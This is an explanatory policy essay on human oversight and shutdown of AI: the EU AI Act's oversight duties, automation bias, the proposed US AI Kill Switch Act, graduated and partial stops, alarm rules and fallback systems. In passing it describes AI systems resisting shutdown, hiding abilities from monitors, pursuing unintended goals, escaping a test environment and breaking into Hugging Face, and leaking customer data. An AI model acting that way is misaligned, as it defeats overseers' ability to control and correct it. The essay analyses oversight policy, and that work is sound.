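The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This seems to rule out the situation in the Polish job centres, where advisers had little training and some managers discouraged overrides. Article 26 sets no test or minimum training for overseers, so it is less clear how much competence is necessary. It also doesn't explicitly require them to practise without AI. An employer could send its staff on a course that teaches them about automation bias but doesn't make them better at catching wrong advice, as may have happened with the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

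Neither duty applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponing them took effect six days earlier. According to the National Law Review, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery is 2 August 2028.

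Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the Act, so the standard on human oversight may largely determine what the five abilities mean in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

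### Green's review of 41 policies

Rules like Article 14 assume that people can do what the rules require of them. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some stressed that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

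Green concluded from earlier experiments that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. He thought the policies could do harm by making it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm. An agency can answer its critics by saying that an official makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official, who may never have had a realistic chance to notice the error.

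His alternative is *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. For example, an employment office might have to show that its advisers catch most wrong classifications in a trial, not just that they have an override button.

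Green's objection is strong against rules that treat a human signature as sufficient, but the evidence doesn't show that people are always poor overseers. False alarms did not mislead the very experienced readers of brain scans, and an agency could test whether its own staff do as well, which is a reason to adopt the first half of Green's proposal. The second half has a practical weakness because a supplier may update its model several times a year, and an approval based on last year's trial is of little use for judging the new version. Agencies would need to repeat the trials after major updates, and probably couldn't hold a full public review each time.

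### Proving automation bias in court

Even if people can oversee a system, it may be hard to prove that a company failed to help them do so. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether the duty concerning automation bias is enforceable. Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of this bias, and awareness is a state of mind. A provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nothing doesn't meet that requirement.

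A court could treat automation bias as evidence that the provider or deployer had failed, but a single decision rarely proves bias. If a loan officer rejects an applicant on a system's wrong advice, she may have followed it blindly or considered it carefully and still made a mistake. To tell which, a court would need many of her decisions, preferably from an experiment.

Suppose a bank's loan officers notice 80% of unjustified rejections when they work alone, but only 60% when the system recommends the rejection. An investigator would need to test them on about 80 unjustified rejections with the system's recommendation and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. A regulator could require a large bank to run such a test, but a rejected applicant can't, even with a lawyer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could look at the officers'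 training and check time stamps for decisions made too quickly.

The right decision can also be unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system has missed its target. Inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who lets this pass may be biased towards the system, or may reasonably think that a difference of one candidate proves nothing. EU discrimination law, which she must also follow, depends more on context than on a fixed percentage.

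The responsibilities don't match the causes of the problem either. The provider designs the screen and writes the manual, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer gets per day and influences how tired she is. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 implies that deployers must also deal with automation bias, although the article doesn't mention it. They also warn that a provider worried about fines could design its system to make overseers too suspicious, and the deployer and the people affected would suffer from the needless overrides.

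Some systems may be exempt from these duties because a provider can decide for itself that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk, for example if it only supports an assessment that a person has already completed. But automation bias can also affect people who use a system only for support. A teacher who has graded an essay may change the grade when the software disagrees, and it is then hard to tell whether its reasons persuaded her or she deferred to it.

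Laux and Ruschemeier want the future standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that providers have to keep up with it. EU data protection law already takes actual practice into account. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it. A bank whose staff sign off every score may therefore comply with the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under that ruling.

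### The American AI Kill Switch bill

Under Article 14, the overseer in the hospital or bank is the one who stops a system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* covers cases where the company that runs the model stops it, if necessary on the government's orders. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If each new model counts as a separate system, a model released in June 2026 could not be covered before January 2027, because it earned nothing in 2025. The bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions within 90 days and then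 every year, so the Secretary could remove this delay.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report any *covered incident* within 15 days of learning about it. There are four kinds:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
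- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The last kind is so broad that, read literally, it might include a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The bill limits this mainly by requiring any emergency order to be proportionate.

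In another respect, the triggers are narrow. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says the bill addresses the problems caused by two recent incidents: the suspension of Fable 5, and a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent built on OpenAI's models. It's doubtful that either would have been a covered incident. An emergency order can be issued only after an incident has occurred, and in Fable 5's case the government knew of a jailbreak but had announced no harm from it. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, and the bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A lawyer could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agent got out, but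 the bill would be clearer if it dealt with escapes explicitly.

### Orders, appeals and penalties

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company would then have to carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and tell users how the order affects them, as far as practicable. Officials would check that the company had complied.

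The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary doesn't respond, the request is denied. The order stays in force during this time, so a company that was shut down by mistake could wait a week for its first answer. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill gives customers no such right. A hospital that had to cancel operations would depend on its supplier to appeal, although the two may have quite different interests.

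A company that defies an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about 15 times its daily revenue from the system. A company whose system brings in more than $7.3 billion a year earns more than the maximum fine each day, so the fine alone might not stop it. The government could also ask a court to order compliance.

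The bill also describes a *graduated framework* of milder measures for when there is a credible risk of an incident. These include slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These measures could make stopping a system much less disruptive, but the bill itself would not require companies to adopt them. When writing the rules, the Secretary would only have to consider requiring them, and would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The Secretary could consider both and still require only a working off switch.

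In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to introduce it again in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

### California and Britain

On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists it among several recent American proposals. A governor's order directs the state's own agencies, and usually can't impose new duties and fines on companies unless a law authorizes it. The order is therefore a step towards the kind of shutdown requirement that the federal bill would create.

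Congress could also limit what California does next. According to Broadband Breakfast, another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. In November, one of its sponsors outlined a proposal that would let states keep stricter laws, but had not published bill text by the end of the month.

The British government rejected an amendment on shutting down AI. A government without a specific power can still try to use a law written for another purpose, as the US Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Fable 5.

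### Who decides, and on what evidence

That improvisation worried Alan Rozenshtein, who writes for the national-security law site Lawfare. He argues, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. In October, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen objected in Lawfare's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that the new proposals also leave it unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

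The federal bill partly answers these objections, because it names the official who decides and defines the incidents. The Secretary must "determine" that an incident has occurred, but the bill doesn't specify how certain the Secretary must be. Most of the relevant records belong to the company, which has 15 days to report, while an emergency may require a decision within hours. A Secretary who acts on the first day may have little evidence beyond a rival company's complaint or a rumour. An order also has no expiry date. If it lapsed after a few days unless the government presented evidence to a court, officials could still act quickly, and a mistaken order would do less damage.

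An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that the bill gives far too much discretion to the government's cybersecurity agency, which would carry it out, and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. Both criticisms have some force. The bill would exempt a cheap model that can break into power stations but cover an expensive one that mostly writes advertisements. However, a company can easily check in advance whether it meets a financial threshold, and there is no similarly simple measure of danger. The piece also warns that the bill would reinforce European fears that the US government could switch off American technology at will.

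Supporters say a reliable shutdown mechanism would make people more willing to use AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared it to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. The comparison works for a quick, temporary stop, but customers may be less reassured if a system they need could be shut down for weeks.

### Smaller stops

A government or company often doesn't have to shut down a whole model. Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe *intervention levels* that range from chips and data centres to networks and software. Each level allows narrow and broad stops. A network operator can block one address or thousands, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the entire building. The level also affects who can carry out the stop, and that person may not work for the company that developed the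 model.

Some companies already sell tools for limited shutdowns. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a customer's whole account. The product also blocks the credentials the agent needs to reach other systems. In 2024, a Washington think tank proposed a much broader control that would make AI chips work only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would cut off the computing power.

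Stopping only part of an AI service costs less than stopping all of it because fewer people lose something they rely on. Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers, and someone is using agents in one account to attack other companies. If a day without the model costs each customer £500 on average, shutting it down for a day would cost them £5 million in total. Disabling only the agents' ability to run commands would cost £1 million, because only 2,000 customers use it and each would lose the same £500 on average.

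| What the provider stops | Customers affected | Stopping cost for one day |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's account | 1 | £500 |
| Running commands, for everyone | 2,000 | £1 million |
| The whole model | 10,000 | £5 million |

The narrow stop may fail, for instance because the attacker has other accounts. Suppose suspending the account has a 70% chance of ending the attack, and the provider needs an hour to find out whether it worked. If it fails, the provider shuts down the model. Trying the narrow stop first reduces the average stopping cost from £5 million to about £1.5 million, but leaves a 30% chance that the attack continues for another hour. It is the better choice unless that hour would cause more than about £11.7 million in damage.

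Feldgoise and colleagues note that different incidents have to be stopped in different ways. Suspending an account works against a customer who misuses a hosted model. If an agent has secretly escaped from its test environment, suspending the account it started from may achieve nothing, and several organisations may have to act together. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who has the power to do that, and how to check that it worked. They are unlikely to work this out during an emergency unless they have prepared for it.

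### Thirty minutes to find a false alarm

Under OpenAI's rule, responders pause the activity that set off an alarm unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The activity therefore stops if they are overwhelmed or unsure, rather than continuing until someone proves it is dangerous.

Suppose that ten of 100 alarms are real, and that the responders recognise 60 of the 90 false alarms in time and never mistake a real alarm for a false one. Under OpenAI's rule, they pause all ten dangerous activities and 30 harmless ones. If they had to confirm the danger within 30 minutes, and managed this for half of the real alarms, they would pause five dangerous activities and no harmless ones. OpenAI's rule is better in this example if letting one dangerous activity continue does more than six times as much harm as one needless pause.

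A research experiment can usually resume after an hour's pause with little loss, but a needless pause in a service that runs operating theatres can hurt people. Half an hour can also be too long to investigate before pausing an agent. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds can run 180 in that time, so for the most dangerous actions it would be safer to pause first and investigate afterwards.

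### Falling back to a weaker system

A proposal called *safe fallback* would reduce the damage from broader shutdowns. Regulators would require providers and their customers to prepare a quick switch from a dangerous system to a weaker one that they trust more, just as hospitals must have backup power. The weaker system could be an earlier model or ordinary software. The provider would test the switch in advance, adapt the instructions to the older model, and add human monitoring while it was in use. Without such a requirement, providers may invest too little in fallbacks, because other people bear much of the damage from a shutdown.

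Suppose a bank uses a new AI model to detect card fraud. Criminals attempt £1 million of fraud a day, and the model stops 95% of it. Then the provider discovers that the model is passing customers' data to outsiders, and needs five days to fix it. The last column shows how much more the bank loses to fraud over those five days than it would if it kept using the new model.

| What the bank uses | Fraud stopped | Daily loss | Extra loss in five days |
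|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 95% | £50,000 | None |
| Older model, kept up to date | 85% | £150,000 | £500,000 |
| Older model, neglected | 60% | £400,000 | £1.75 million |
| Staff alone | 40% | £600,000 | £2.75 million |

A well-maintained fallback saves the bank £2.25 million in this shutdown. If maintaining it costs £450,000 a year, it pays for itself as long as the bank needs it at least once every five years. It also gives the bank a financial reason to stop the new model if the leak would cost more than £500,000 in those five days, rather than only if it would cost more than £2.75 million.

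The first weak point, as the table also shows, is that a backup becomes less reliable when it sits idle. Criminals change their methods, the bank changes its software, and nobody notices that the older model no longer handles either well. Hospitals run their generators regularly for this reason. The bank could let the older model handle all payments for one day a month, or run it alongside the new one and see which payments they disagree on. Both options cost money, and a manager looking for savings may see the older model only as a worse version of the new one.

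There may also be too few staff to run the fallback, or they may have lost the skills it requires. A less accurate model refers more payments to people for review. If the new model refers 200 payments a day and the older one refers 1,000, reviewing them at five minutes each takes 83 hours a day instead of 17. A bank that has cut its fraud team to two people would need about ten who can recognize fraud. A fallback plan should therefore cover staff as well as software.

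Finally, the older model may have the same fault. If there is a 30% chance of this, the average saving per shutdown falls from £2.25 million to about £1.6 million, and the bank would need the fallback about once every three and a half years to justify its cost. If the fault is known, the provider can test the older model for the same leak before switching. This is much harder if nobody understands the fault, or if a model is deliberately hiding what it does and the company trained both versions in the same way. A model from another company is less likely to share the fault, as are simple rules, such as blocking foreign payments above £500 until the customer confirms them. These rules would annoy many customers, but the bank's staff could check every one.

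If thousands of customers switch to an older model at once, a provider that runs both models can serve them with the chips it frees by stopping the new one. Customers who plan to move to a different company can't count on those chips. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises technology managers to cover such interventions in their contracts without waiting for a law. A bank could ask its supplier to guarantee capacity on the older model and to let the bank test it.
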